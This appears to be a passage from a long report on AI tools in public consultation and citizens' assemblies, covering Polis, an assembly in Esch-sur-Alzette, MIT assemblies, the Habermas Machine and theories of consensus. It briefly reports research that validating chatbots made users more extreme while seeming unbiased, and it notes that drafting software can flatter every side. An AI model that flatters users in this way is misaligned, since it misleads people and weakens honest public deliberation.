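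Connor drew on the developers' public talks, interviews and papers, on media coverage, on published Polis data and on correspondence with de la Rive Box. Nobody from the Computational Democracy Project responded to requests for contact. These sources are good evidence of how the developers think and how they present their work to different audiences. At a conference on democracy, for example, the co-founder Colin Megill defended the lack of replies on Polis as a way to include people who rarely write. On the company's blog, he had explained that it produces data a machine can analyse. The sources can't show how participants understood the results, whether officials mistook them for a joint decision, or how often organisers have had the Dutch association's experience.

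The charge of illusion is most convincing for text written by AI. Connor's examples of generic agreement are the six statements Claude wrote, which residents never voted on. The statements residents did approve count against the charge, because they contain named targets, material grievances and several actions a city could take. Voting without discussion evidently doesn't have to remove the politics from a consultation.

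Small and colleagues describe Polis's output as a map of opinion to feed into later stages, which is a more modest claim than the word "consensus" suggests. Their diagram of vTaiwan puts face-to-face dialogue between the vote and the law. Connor acknowledges that some supporters also see Polis as a supplement to discussion, not a replacement for it. In Taiwan, the meeting exposed contradictions that the scores had not shown. The consultation page also carried a warning that the system was meant to find different groups and shared views, not to count people.

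In its analysis, Uber ignored that warning and presented percentages of self-selected voters as the consensus of Taiwanese society. An opinion map is useful if people discuss it, but a company or a minister can just as easily skip the discussion and quote the headline figure.

### Why the cases cannot settle cause

In the Uber consultation and both Bowling Green conversations, participants chose whether to join and could come and go. On the third day of official voting in Taiwan, the group that wanted to regulate or suspend Uber seemed to be larger, but by the end the pro-Uber group was. Changes in how the software grouped participants may explain some of this shift, but new arrivals could also have contributed. Advertising for a diverse crowd helps, though it doesn't produce a random sample. Anthropic's exercise did better on this point by recruiting a sample meant to resemble the US population,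 but it screened for people who had some familiarity with AI.

There is also nothing to compare the outcomes with. Taiwan did not run a second Uber consultation by ordinary written comments, so nobody knows whether the ministry would have written the same taxi rule without Polis. Given the ministry's conditions of January 2015, it might have written much of the same rule anyway. The wording of the leading statements has no controlled comparison either. Bowling Green's residents wrote more concrete statements than Taiwan's participants, but they were asked what should change in their town, while Taiwan's participants were told to start with "I feel". The two consultations also differed in language, subject and moderation. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but the scoring formula can't, because it was essentially the same in both.

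Publicity probably makes the record look better than it is. The BBC and *Wired* praised vTaiwan, and researchers have kept returning to the Uber case, partly because it was unusual in leading to regulation. Connor learned about the Dutch trial only because someone at another organisation suggested contacting de la Rive Box, and found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. An association that tries a free tool once and gives up has little reason to publish a report about it. There is no register of all consultations, including the abandoned ones, so the share that led to a specific rule is unknown.

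## AI in citizens' assemblies and town halls

Members of a citizens' assembly talk for days before they vote, so software can process hours of speech as well as votes. Organisers have used it to transcribe and translate conversations, combine discussions from several tables, time speakers and help draft recommendations. A 2026 assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, is a good case to follow from start to finish because its final report names the software and includes the votes.

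### A phone on every table

Esch invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents. Of the 551 who registered, the organisers selected 40 to reflect the city's diversity. They met seven times between March and June to discuss how public spaces could strengthen community life. *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) gives the facilitators' own account. The team used Dembrane to record and analyse table conversations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to structure documents and support drafting, and DeepL for extra translation. Facilitators reviewed everything the software produced.

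*Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) describes how a facilitator put a phone in the middle of each table and Dembrane transcribed the conversation in that table's language. Members could pause the recording. At the end of each discussion, they and the facilitator checked Dembrane's analysis and corrected anything it had misrepresented. The tables then used the corrected analyses to report back to the whole assembly.

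Translation became more important than the organisers had planned. They first mixed languages at each table and had people interpret for one another, but this slowed the conversation and made some members reluctant to speak. After the first session, they seated members by language. This made it easier to talk, but members at French-speaking tables heard the reasons given at Luxembourgish-speaking tables mainly through summaries and plenary interpretation. Members were therefore less likely to notice if a summary of another table's discussion left something out.

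Dembrane does not identify speakers, which protects members' privacy but means the analysis can't show whether five people raised a concern or one person raised it five times. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies and helped design this one, expected the tool to bring back topics that someone raised once and the group then forgot. That would counter the usual bias towards popular points, but DemocracyNext describes it as a planned use and gives no results. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry work for DemocracyNext and wrote before the assembly finished, so their praise for the software is not an independent evaluation.

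### From 91 ideas to 73 measures

The path from the tables to the final report had several stages, and the role of software is clearer at some than at others:

| Stage | Result | Known role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Table discussions | Summaries for the whole assembly | Dembrane transcribed, analysed and translated; members corrected |
| Guiding ideas | 91 ideas | Members wrote the cards |
| Condensing | 30 drafting ideas in four themes | Not stated |
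| Drafting | 80 proposed measures | Members drafted in groups |
| City review | 52 measures judged feasible as written | None reported |
| Final vote | 73 measures adopted | None reported |
| Final report | Prose version of each recommendation | Claude supported drafting; extent not stated |

The largest cut, from 91 ideas to 30, is also the least documented. Anton and Thielen explain that many ideas overlapped or repeated one another in different languages, but they don't say who or what decided which ones belonged together. Claude may have done some of the grouping, since the team used it to structure documents, or a facilitator may have sorted the cards by hand. The aim was to organise ideas rather than remove them, but it is hard to merge three into one without losing a detail or a reason.

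The design of the cards also affected how many reasons members recorded. In the first thematic session, members completed the sentence "Public spaces in Esch should… because…". In the next two, the prompt stopped after "should…". The groups gave reasons again at the drafting stage, when they had to explain why each proposal mattered and what trade-offs it involved.

City officials then reviewed the 80 measures and judged 15 unclear, 7 feasible only with adjustments and 6 not feasible for now. Members kept control of the recommendations but made the wording more precise where officials had found it vague. Several of the final measures are very specific. One would set aside 1% of the budget of every major public-space project for involving residents, and another would combine new one-way streets with a 30 km/h limit and physical traffic calming.

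In the final vote, members could agree, register a minor concern or make a serious objection. A measure would fail if more than eight people (20% of 40 members) objected. But the tables record only 22 to 28 votes per measure, so blocking one would have taken objections from about a third of the voters or more. No measure drew more than one objection.

Members were willing to support detailed proposals. The 1% rule had 22 agreements and three minor concerns. The most contested measure, a fairly general proposal to establish neighbourhood centres, had 15 agreements and 11 minor concerns. It passed, and the table shows that many members had doubts but not what they were.

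### Wording that members did not vote on

Each recommendation in the Esch report has a prose version and a table of the measures members voted on, and the two don't always match. On safety, members approved an annual meeting, rotating between neighbourhoods, about life in Esch. The prose instead recommends a survey every two years, run with a professional partner such as a university. Members had also dropped a plan to compare feelings of insecurity with actual incidents, yet the suggested first step is to define the method for that comparison.

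Two other recommendations still contain what look like editing notes against presenting a particular item as adopted "unless confirmed elsewhere".

Claude may not have made these mistakes, since the report doesn't identify who wrote the passages. An editor working from an old draft could easily have made them in the 19 days between the vote and the handover. A journalist who quoted the report's prose on safety would credit the assembly with a survey that is not among the measures it adopted. Printing the voted wording as the recommendation and labelling everything else as commentary would largely solve the problem.

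### What happened to the other ideas

Researchers at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication could trace lost ideas more closely because they recorded everything. In January 2025 they held a three-day assembly of 19 undergraduates on campus sustainability, with a microphone for each student. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* reports that a language model found 488 suggestions in more than 40 hours of audio. The students drafted 29 recommendations, and 16 received the required 80% approval.

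The researchers looked for lost ideas by using a numerical measure of meaning to pick the 100 suggestions furthest from any final recommendation. Of these, 54 were concrete proposals, and the researchers judged 13 to be workable ideas that the recommendations had missed. They concluded that most of the gap reflected healthy deliberation, in which people repeat ideas, express general priorities and drop suggestions that don't hold up. This is fairly reassuring, but they chose the 13 using their own judgement, did not examine the other 388 suggestions in the same way, and could not establish why the 13 had been lost.

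One proposal shows how a result can mislead officials even when people make every decision. On the second day, a recommendation that MIT sell its endowment's fossil fuel holdings passed a preliminary vote. The students then added a five-year deadline and consulted experts. One student, who had supported the idea mainly as a public statement, moved from "agree" to "neutral" after hearing that fossil fuel investments were a tiny part of the endowment and would be difficult to sell. A neutral vote counted the same as a vote against.

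Six others withdrew their support. Three said they had changed their minds, and three said the assembly's guiding question had affected how they voted. Support for the recommendation fell below 80%, so it was not among the 16 that passed and went to MIT's Office of Sustainability. Anyone who saw only that list might conclude that the students didn't care about divestment, but the student whose views the researchers traced still valued it in principle.

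The voting rule was partly responsible. With 19 voters and an 80% threshold, four people who don't agree can block a proposal. If Esch had used the same threshold, two of its 73 measures, including the neighbourhood centres, would have failed on the recorded votes. Members might have voted differently under a stricter rule, but the comparison shows that assemblies also select text by approval, even without software.

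In this case, the researchers used AI to help recover the missing reasons by building a profile of each student that linked votes to the student's own words at each stage. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes how BCause, a platform also meant to keep positions and reasons together, sorts meeting transcripts into questions, positions and arguments. A human curator reviews the result, and people can then continue the discussion online. The platform's short summary covers the most contested positions, which a summary of common ground would probably leave out.

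### Automated moderators and absent people

Software can also affect what people say. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform uses 45-second turns and gives every small group the same conditions, which is useful for research. *Beyond Polarization* draws on three events held on the platform, two Meta Community Forums and Shaping Our Future. For Shaping Our Future, the researchers could link each group's transcript to its members' survey answers from before and after the discussion.

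In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues at DemocracyNext and elsewhere criticize the platform's approach to speaking time. They argue that people need different amounts of time, because some are practised speakers and others have a personal story to tell. A facilitator they consulted feared that strict limits would make some participants anxious or leave them feeling silenced.

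On Mill Lane, a confident trader could probably argue against the closure in 45 seconds, while the carer might need two minutes to explain why the 8.30 visit can't move. Short turns could therefore favour points that are easy to quote. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by checking whether people in Stanford's transcripts give fewer reasons when they are close to the time limit. Without limits, though, confident speakers may take most of the time. In the Finnish trial of an automated platform, opinions shifted about as much as they did with human moderators, so any harm from automation does not seem to show up in that measure.

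*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool used at MIT's 2025 assembly. It listened for half an hour while four groups of students drafted questions for experts, and facilitators then used it to generate profiles of people with a stake in the issue. Each group chose one profile and read what that person might disagree with or think the group had missed. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC hosts its second Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly* gives the example of a local small business owner who wants to know about MIT's sustainability goals. Such a profile can prompt a question that nobody had thought of, but the students would still need a real shopkeeper to tell them when they have misunderstood the business.

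### Deliberative muscles

Most evaluations measure whether AI improves the discussion or its result, but Chwalisz and colleagues ask whether people are better at deliberating afterwards. They describe seven abilities, or "muscles", that people strengthen through practice: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

They judge tools by a distinction they take from David Krakauer. A complementary tool leaves people with the skill after they stop using it, as practice with an abacus leaves them better at arithmetic. With a competitive tool, the skill declines. They sort uses of AI roughly as follows:

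- **Likely to help:** translation and captioning, private prompts that ask people what experience or value lies behind their view, and tools that point out a neglected perspective or an objection that an emerging consensus hasn't answered.
- **Acceptable with care:** first-draft summaries that members revise, and software that cuts a long list of members' questions for experts to a manageable number.
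- **Likely to harm:** AI that writes people's contributions for them, simulated people who replace real testimony, and consensus generators such as the Habermas Machine, which keep participants apart.

These are mostly predictions. Krakauer's distinction can be tested, but Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tools haven't been tested, so they "must reason deductively". The most relevant experiment they cite found that ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension made people perform worse once the help was gone. This result makes the worry plausible, but those tasks are very different from working out a compromise with a neighbour.

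Their evidence on group summaries comes from practitioners. One facilitator called sorting ideas into themes the heart of the process, and others said that energy left the room when AI took over. They have watched many groups at work, but they also have a professional interest in facilitation. Two of the writers, by contrast, have an interest in the use of software for this field, since Jorim Theuns co-founded Dembrane and Eugene Yi co-founded Cortico, which both make it. The paper presents Dembrane's summaries in Esch as a good use of AI.

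Some tools, such as The Empty Chair, are hard to classify. It raises neglected perspectives, which the paper supports, but does so through simulated people, which the paper treats with caution. Its value depends on whether the simulation adds to real testimony or replaces it. That depends more on the organiser than on the software, and an organiser with little money will be tempted to replace real testimony.

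The theory would be fairly simple to test. People at half the tables in an assembly, chosen at random, could sort their own ideas into themes, while people at the other tables corrected an AI's first attempt. A month later, every table could discuss a new issue without AI, and raters who didn't know which tables had used AI before could score the discussions.

People may also reject the standard. A council deciding on Mill Lane may care more about a workable closure than about residents' facilitation skills. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that there is no single answer when a tool produces a better recommendation than participants could have written. But their argument is relevant to quotability, because residents who have argued over what belongs under "safety" know what the word leaves out and can object when a councillor misuses it. If software did the sorting, they may not notice the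 misuse.

Polished wording could have a similar effect on individuals. Shutaro Aoyama helped develop a tool that asks participants in Japanese deliberations to reflect on their views. He warns of what he calls "ventriloquism with good UX", in which such a system makes someone's thoughts sound coherent and presents the result as that person's own.

### Four thousand responses in Fort Collins

Public accounts of AI in town halls and other open local consultations are much thinner. Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a hotly contested land-use issue. Residents wrote these responses for the city to read, so the case is closer to an online consultation than to a meeting.

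Weinberg says a city government could not have worked at this scale before, which seems too strong. At five minutes each, 4,000 responses take about 330 hours to read, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person, and sorting and comparing them would take more time. The work would be a serious expense for a city, but a small team could do it. Weinberg gives no tool, cost or outcome in this brief account, so it doesn't show whether AI helped the city understand residents better or changed its decision.

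The article's examples of how summaries can fail are hypothetical. In one, a state receives 15,000 responses about healthcare, and the summary turns a real split over whether to prioritize rural clinics or urban hospitals into broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Summaries could plausibly create an empty consensus this way, but an invented example isn't evidence of how often it happens.

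Weinberg proposes that public bodies use a summarizing tool only if independent tests show that it preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people do. Weinberg also proposes that participants be able to see how the software categorised their input and report mistakes. The corrections at the tables in Esch come close to this second proposal. The first proposal is harder for a city to adopt because, as Weinberg points out, most public institutions lack the staff to test these tools or challenge the companies that sell them.

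### Who uses the results

According to the City of Esch's *Official presentation of the recommendations*, nearly 100 people came to the handover on 25 June, where members presented their "key recommendations" and the mayor promised to examine the proposals carefully. An evening event leaves little time for details such as parking or bin collection, and anyone who receives 73 measures has to decide which to mention first.

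The executive summary of the Esch report is similarly selective. It describes a vision of public spaces that are "greener, cleaner, safer, more accessible, and more welcoming", which could have come from Mill Lane. It omits the 1% rule and lists neighbourhood centres without the 11 minor concerns. AI may have helped write it, but people summarized long reports this way before language models existed.

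Several members also made a more distinctive request, that the city centre be more "heemlech", a Luxembourgish word that Anton and Thielen explain as welcoming, comfortable and familiar. The word is memorable and expresses something that a list of benches and trees does not, but a planner would still need the list.

Not all officials want short, quotable lines. The departments that reviewed the drafts in Esch needed to know what each measure would require, and they asked for clarification when they couldn't tell. The pressure for quotable wording probably comes more from speeches, press coverage and summaries than from the people who carry out the measures. If so, having those people review drafts early can help prevent empty wording.

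A climate assembly in Bologna, Italy, suggests that a quotable line can also be substantive. Its members made more than 120 proposals, and the council fully or partly approved about half, explaining each decision. Energy Cities' *Citizens Assemblies Factsheets 2024* (2024) singles out the "3/30/300" rule, which calls for at least three trees visible from every property, 30% vegetation cover in every neighbourhood, and a green space within 300 metres of every home. The rule is easy to repeat, and a planner can check whether a street meets it. However, it leaves out the reasoning, such as why the limit is 300 metres rather than 500. The factsheet does not mention AI, so the choice of this rule seems to reflect an ordinary human preference for catchy examples.

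These cases show what organisers put forward, but not what officials read or journalists cite, which evaluators can study directly. *Evaluation Biergerkommitee Lëtzebuerg 2050*, which covers an earlier climate assembly in Luxembourg, includes chapters on the official response and on the amount, type and placement of media coverage. Evaluators could also match the wording of news stories and council papers with the recommendations, as Spangher and colleagues did with public comments and federal rules. Comparing assemblies with and without AI drafting would then show whether the software strengthens the tendency to favour general lines.

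Esch's assembly asked the city to answer every recommendation in writing, give reasons for any refusal or delay, name the responsible department where possible, and hold a follow-up meeting before summer 2027. If the city responds to each measure individually, it will have to address the 1% rule and the neighbourhood centres, regardless of what people quoted on the night of the handover.

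## Is agreement the right goal?

Members in Esch voted separately on 73 measures and never had to accept one statement as the view of the whole assembly. Tools such as the Habermas Machine are designed to produce such a statement. Most of the criticism so far has been that these statements may be vague, one-sided or cut off from the reasons behind them. Some political theorists object to the goal of a shared statement, even when the statement is as definite as the timed closure of Mill Lane.

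### Agreement and the reasons behind it

One objection comes from Habermas's own theory of democracy. It has three premises:

1. A political decision has authority over people if all of them could accept it in a free exchange of reasons.
2. The authority comes from that exchange, and not merely from everyone saying yes.
3. Software that predicts approval can find a text everyone accepts without any such exchange.

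If all three are true, the software's text lacks authority, however many people endorse it.

The first premise is close to Habermas's wording. Jezierska (2019), in *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, quotes his principle that laws are legitimate only if they can win the assent of all citizens in a process of discussion. Habermas also holds that consensus "must rest on identical reasons able to convince the parties in the same way", so people who agree for different reasons have reached only a compromise.

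By this standard, Mill Lane's parents and traders would have a compromise rather than a consensus if the parents accepted the closure to protect children and the traders accepted it because of the six-month review. The closure could still be legitimate, since Habermas also gives compromise, bargaining and voting a proper place in politics. Much of what Polis and the Habermas Machine find is probably compromise in this sense, because neither checks whether people approve for the same reasons.

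It is also doubtful that deliberation should aim for identical reasons. Jezierska thinks demanding them verges on groupthink and wastes what people with different experiences can contribute. A council would learn more from two groups that support a closure for different reasons than from two that give the same reason.

Theorists disagree about how much Habermas wanted consensus. Google DeepMind's researchers named the Habermas Machine after him because, in their summary, he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Palomo Hernández calls this reading a misunderstanding. In a 2022 article, Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". People have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions, but their deliberation has not failed if they end up disagreeing.

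According to Jezierska's history, Habermas once held that a rational consensus was achievable in principle. He later conceded that a final consensus would leave people with nothing more to discuss and so could not be a meaningful goal, but he kept consensus as an ideal that guides discussion. DeepMind's researchers therefore had some basis for linking Habermas to consensus, though they seem to have simplified his position and perhaps relied on an older version of it.

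Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also compares the machine with Habermas's theory and is more open to the technology. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement consensus-generating software produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality underlies the software.

Defenders of the machine can challenge the third premise, because participants do contribute reasons. They write opinions, criticize the first winning statement and vote on the drafts. It also shouldn't matter much where a draft comes from. A human mediator may guess at a compromise, and the parties can still examine it and adopt it for good reasons. Predicted approval is then only a way to find drafts worth discussing.

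This is a good reply, but it depends on people being able to test the draft properly. A trader who criticizes the closure through the Habermas Machine gets a revised text, but no parent has to answer the criticism. The trader also can't get a serious defense of the draft from the software. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots aren't communicative agents in Habermas's framework, because they adapt to what people type but don't reflect on their own norms and change course.

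Habermas also makes every consensus depend on each participant's power to say no. The machine's users can rank a draft last, but they can't stop the procedure from ending with a group statement. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement. In practice it produces a winning text whether or not everyone agrees. It did so for the group that discussed compulsory voting, although one of the five members still disagreed at the end. An organiser could easily present such a text as an agreement.

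The argument from process is therefore a strong objection to any use in which private approval is the last step, but a much weaker one if the draft is the first item at a meeting where parents and traders can question one another.

### Who loses when a group declares consensus

Agonists, who see conflict as a permanent part of politics, have a more basic objection. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, agrees with Habermas that democracy needs more than adding up preferences, but thinks deliberative theorists misunderstand its main task. She focuses on their distinction between "mere agreement" and "rational consensus". If that distinction fails, any agreement partly reflects who had power when people made it, and calling it rational makes the losers look unreasonable.

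The argument assumes that reason can't resolve some conflicts. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), takes this from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can clash in ways that can never be fully reconciled. That seems right for some issues, but Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, in *The consensus paradox*, think critics of consensus often exaggerate how intractable political disagreements are. Most of the dispute over Mill Lane is about hours, exemptions and review dates, which people can adjust until both sides can live with the result, whereas a dispute about abortion leaves much less room for such adjustments.

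A second premise is that every settlement leaves somebody worse off or unheard. Vasilev accepts much of this in *The Uneasy Alliance between Consensus and Democracy* (2015), warning that consensus can press people to assimilate and push unusual views to the margins. But Vasilev points out that consensus also lets people share aims, and argues that anyone who values pluralism can't reject consensus altogether.

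If three wheelchair users on Mill Lane wanted lower kerbs, fierce public argument would let them state their case, but they couldn't outvote anyone and would get the kerbs only if other residents came to agree with them. Agonists also need some agreement, at least on the rules under which opponents compete. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer note that even Mouffe allows consensus some role, if only as a temporary stabilization of power.

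Vasilev's solution is to treat consensus as a matter of degree. Residents might agree almost completely that the school gate is dangerous, agree fairly well on a closure, and disagree about its hours. A consensus tool can report all three levels of agreement, but not in a single statement with one approval figure.

The last premise, that declaring a consensus hides who lost, matters most for software. Wichers argues that democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". A defeated side keeps its standing and can try to reverse the decision later. A council vote of seven to five for the closure would put five named councillors on record against it, but if a model drops the traders' objection while drafting a statement, the traders may not know they lost.

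Wichers also makes the stronger claim that any system optimizing for consensus will systematically give dissent too little weight. The Habermas Machine data don't clearly support this, because the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Some of the content of those opinions may still have been lost.

AI can also help people find a disagreement worth having. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, the new party Team Mirai ran a chatbot that explained its proposals and asked voters about their concerns. According to Wichers, it answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted the consumption tax cuts that other parties were promising. Team Mirai decided to represent the doubters and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote.

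A tool designed to find consensus might well have reported that everyone wanted help with the cost of living. The chatbot may not have caused the election result, and it had limits, since the published code included a list of blocked words. But voters could judge what the party did with the answers.

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticize "deliberative technosolutionism", the habit of treating the weaknesses of citizens' assemblies as technical problems, such as size or speed, that software can fix. They think the real weakness is that assemblies involve people as separate individuals and leave out the unions, parties and movements that can keep pressing a demand afterwards, so a better statement would not satisfy them.

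Oleart and Palomo Hernández draw partly on EU citizens' panels they observed. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, participants received virtual reality goggles but held their online session almost entirely by ordinary video call. In the final recommendations, the panel urged the EU to work closely with private companies, a position the two researchers consider very friendly to business. For a panel on studying and training abroad, organisers used an AI image generator to create portraits of people the policy should help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels.

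The portraits are a good example of technology being used in place of absent people. The recommendations are weaker evidence, because participants may simply have wanted cooperation with business. The wider criticism also applies to assemblies that use only pen and paper. It still matters on Mill Lane, where a traders' association could hold the council to its six-month review, while 200 traders who each clicked "agree" probably could not. The council could still invite the association if it used a consensus tool, but the tool gives it an excuse not to.

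### The consensus paradox

Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer see a problem even with a sincere and well-reasoned consensus: it removes the disagreement that later deliberation needs. Their argument combines claims of different kinds:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People who give one another reasons are aiming at agreement | Conceptual |
| Discussion among people who disagree produces better-reasoned decisions | Empirical |
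| Agreements must stay open to revision as facts and populations change | Normative |
| After reaching consensus, people discuss the issue less well | Mostly empirical |

The first premise rests on what it means to justify something. A trader who gives the parents a reason to oppose the closure implies that they should accept that reason. If everyone does this, and everyone is willing to give way to a better argument, they are all aiming at agreement, even if they never expect to reach it. Jezierska would reject this step, because people can also give reasons to be understood. But the other premises would still give any group that did reach consensus reason to be cautious.

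Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer suggest three ways in which consensus could weaken later discussion. The first is stagnation, in which people stop developing new arguments. This follows from the second premise, because if disagreement improves arguments, they should improve more slowly without it.

The claims about forgetfulness and conformism are psychological. People who no longer have to defend a view may forget why they hold it. John Stuart Mill warned that even a true opinion becomes a kind of prejudice if nobody contests it. People may also keep quiet to avoid standing out. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants were more likely to get an obvious question wrong after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. Research on public opinion partly supports the related "spiral of silence" theory that people who think they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes the majority look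 larger.

None of this research directly tests what happens to a public debate after a formal agreement. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer say that researchers have largely neglected this question and propose studying it in experiments and parliamentary debates. Their paradox is therefore a plausible but unproven hypothesis about politics. They also expect the risk to grow as a group approaches complete consensus, so a compromise with known opponents should do less harm than unanimity.

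The damage could spread to other decisions. In their example, a parliament unanimously bans abortion because it considers embryos human. Years later, it has to decide on embryo research, where the same argument is relevant, but nobody has challenged it since the ban. Mill Lane could have a smaller version of this problem. A future council might copy the closure on a street with a doctor's surgery, having forgotten that a carer explained why an 8.30 visit couldn't move.

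Software could help prevent forgetting by keeping the carer's comment beside the decision. It can't do much about stagnation, because storing an objection doesn't replace having someone who still believes it.

Conformism might get worse, because people conform to what they think others believe. A trader with doubts could keep quiet after seeing a headline that 95% of residents agree, even if the statement they agreed with only calls for a safe and welcoming street. The town would then lose dissenting views without having settled anything. This would be a practical harm from what Connor calls an "illusion of consensus". To test for it, a council could show the headline to a random half of residents before reopening the issue, and compare how many in each half object.

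### Groups still have to decide

The Habermas Machine's developers defend their goal by calling agreement "a prerequisite to act collectively". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a council can close a street by seven votes to five. Jezierska recommends that people deliberate to understand one another and then vote.

A group needs the losing side to accept the decision. Enríquez and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more willing to accept unfavourable outcomes when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. A trader who still opposes the closure might accept it on those terms, but a tool that measures only agreement would count that trader as a failure.

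A more modest defence is that common ground is worth finding where it exists. Somebody has to draft proposals, and a closure that both parents and traders accept is more likely to survive the next election than one imposed by either group. Even Sætra allows that technology might be able to optimize the search for consensus, but denies that it can optimize deliberation.

Enríquez and colleagues support AI-assisted deliberation if it preserves people's agency, encourages mutual respect, promotes equality and adds to active citizenship without replacing it. They want language models kept at a distance from formal decisions. They also reject speed as a goal in itself, because people need time to understand other views and reconsider their own. If AI produces a consensus without that effort, people miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable.

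They cite some evidence for their warning about user satisfaction. In experiments, chatbots that validated people's opinions made those people more extreme and more certain. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one biased, although both were equally biased in opposite directions. People's ratings may therefore not show that a tool flatters them.

Flattery works slightly differently in a group statement, because flattering the parents may annoy the traders. Flattering one side is therefore risky, but the software can still flatter everyone by saying that they all care about safety and community.

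Enríquez and colleagues conclude that developers should judge these systems by the quality of deliberation, not by engagement or satisfaction. Yet their proposed benchmarks include "consensus formation", and they call for systems that promote "consensus-building discourse". Such a benchmark could again reward the welcoming line unless other measures penalized it.

Searching for common ground is easier to defend if dissent stays on the record. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every AI-drafted statement include a "tension" line listing the value conflicts the statement leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round, with a higher limit for people from small groups. Nothing would become final until people ratified it.

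On Mill Lane, the tension line might read: "Some traders expect to lose customers they can't afford to lose, and the six-month review does not reassure them." But if everybody votes on the whole text, a softer line would probably win more approval. It would be safer to let the dissenters write this line and to keep it out of the vote. The proposal has not been tested, so nobody knows whether organisers would quote the tension line or cut it.

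A tool could also look for agreement about the dispute itself. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer describe one version, "meta-consensus", in which people agree on what is at issue but not necessarily on what to do. Parents and traders might all accept the statement "We disagree about how much lost trade a safer school run is worth, and nobody has measured how much trade the closure would cost." This could get nearly as much approval as the welcoming line, but it keeps the disagreement visible, and the council could see from it what to find out next.

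### Which tools the objections reach

Two of these objections apply equally to any successful consensus, whether it comes from software, a skilled human mediator or an assembly's unanimous vote, so they give no special reason to distrust software. The first is that every consensus conceals a defeat, which better drafting can't fix. The second is that agreement weakens later debate, in which case an excellent statement may do more harm than a poor one. This second objection also depends on psychological effects that researchers have yet to demonstrate after real public agreements.

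The argument from process is narrower. It rules out treating privately approved text as the outcome of a deliberation, but it allows software to draft something for people to argue about. The complaint about hidden losers is narrower still, because an organiser can address most of it by publishing each group's votes and the dissenters' own reasons next to the statement.

A timed closure published in that way, after a meeting where traders could question parents, would satisfy everyone except the strictest agonists. Even the argument from action, the best defence of consensus tools, does not support the welcoming line, because the line does not help the council decide what to do about the street.

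## Measures that count reasons and disagreement

A council that publishes dissenters' reasons beside an agreed statement still needs a way to judge the discussion that produced it. Approval of the statement can't show whether people gave reasons, whether anyone considered them, or whose views the statement leaves out. Researchers have developed measures and procedures to check for these things, but people or software can learn to satisfy most of them, just as they can learn to win approval.

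### Scoring how people argue

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which political scientists published in 2003, is one of the most widely used measures of deliberation. They designed it for parliamentary debates, and coders apply it to a transcript speech by speech. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, lists its five dimensions:

- Participation: whether people can take part freely.
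- Level of justification: how completely a speaker connects a demand to reasons.
- Content of justification: whether those reasons appeal to one group's interests or to the common good.
- Respect: how the speaker treats other people, their demands and their counterarguments.
- Constructive politics: whether the speaker only restates a position or offers something others might accept.

On Mill Lane, a trader who says "No closure, full stop" would score badly on justification and constructive politics. The baker would score much higher with "The school run brings in a third of my takings, so closing the street would hurt, but I could live with half an hour." Approval voting might rank the trader's comment above the baker's.

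The index therefore gives higher scores to people who state their reasons, but it measures the discussion and not the resulting text. A group could argue well for three hours and still publish the line about a safe and welcoming street. The index's "constructive politics" component also favours compromise, so a wheelchair user who argues well for lower kerbs but refuses to trade them away would score lower.

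Practised speakers may have an advantage as well. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, cite an analysis of Europolis, a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll, in which the least educated participants were the least skilled deliberators. They also object, more broadly, that the index treats good deliberation as good procedure and doesn't measure whether people weighed what they heard.

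Language models can imitate good procedure very well. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reports 1,320 simulated discussions in groups of five AI participants, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Software that automates this kind of coding gave them an average score of 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for the people in Europolis. The AI participants were respectful and gave plenty of reasons, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. A tool that drafts or polishes people's contributions could presumably raise a real group's score in the same way without anyone thinking harder.

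### Do people's reasons fit their choices?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) uses private surveys before and after a discussion, so fluent talk alone can't raise it. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a shorter list of policy options, called preferences. The index then compares every pair of participants to see whether they agree about as much on preferences as they do on considerations.

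Flechtner gives the calculation in a simple form:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs)

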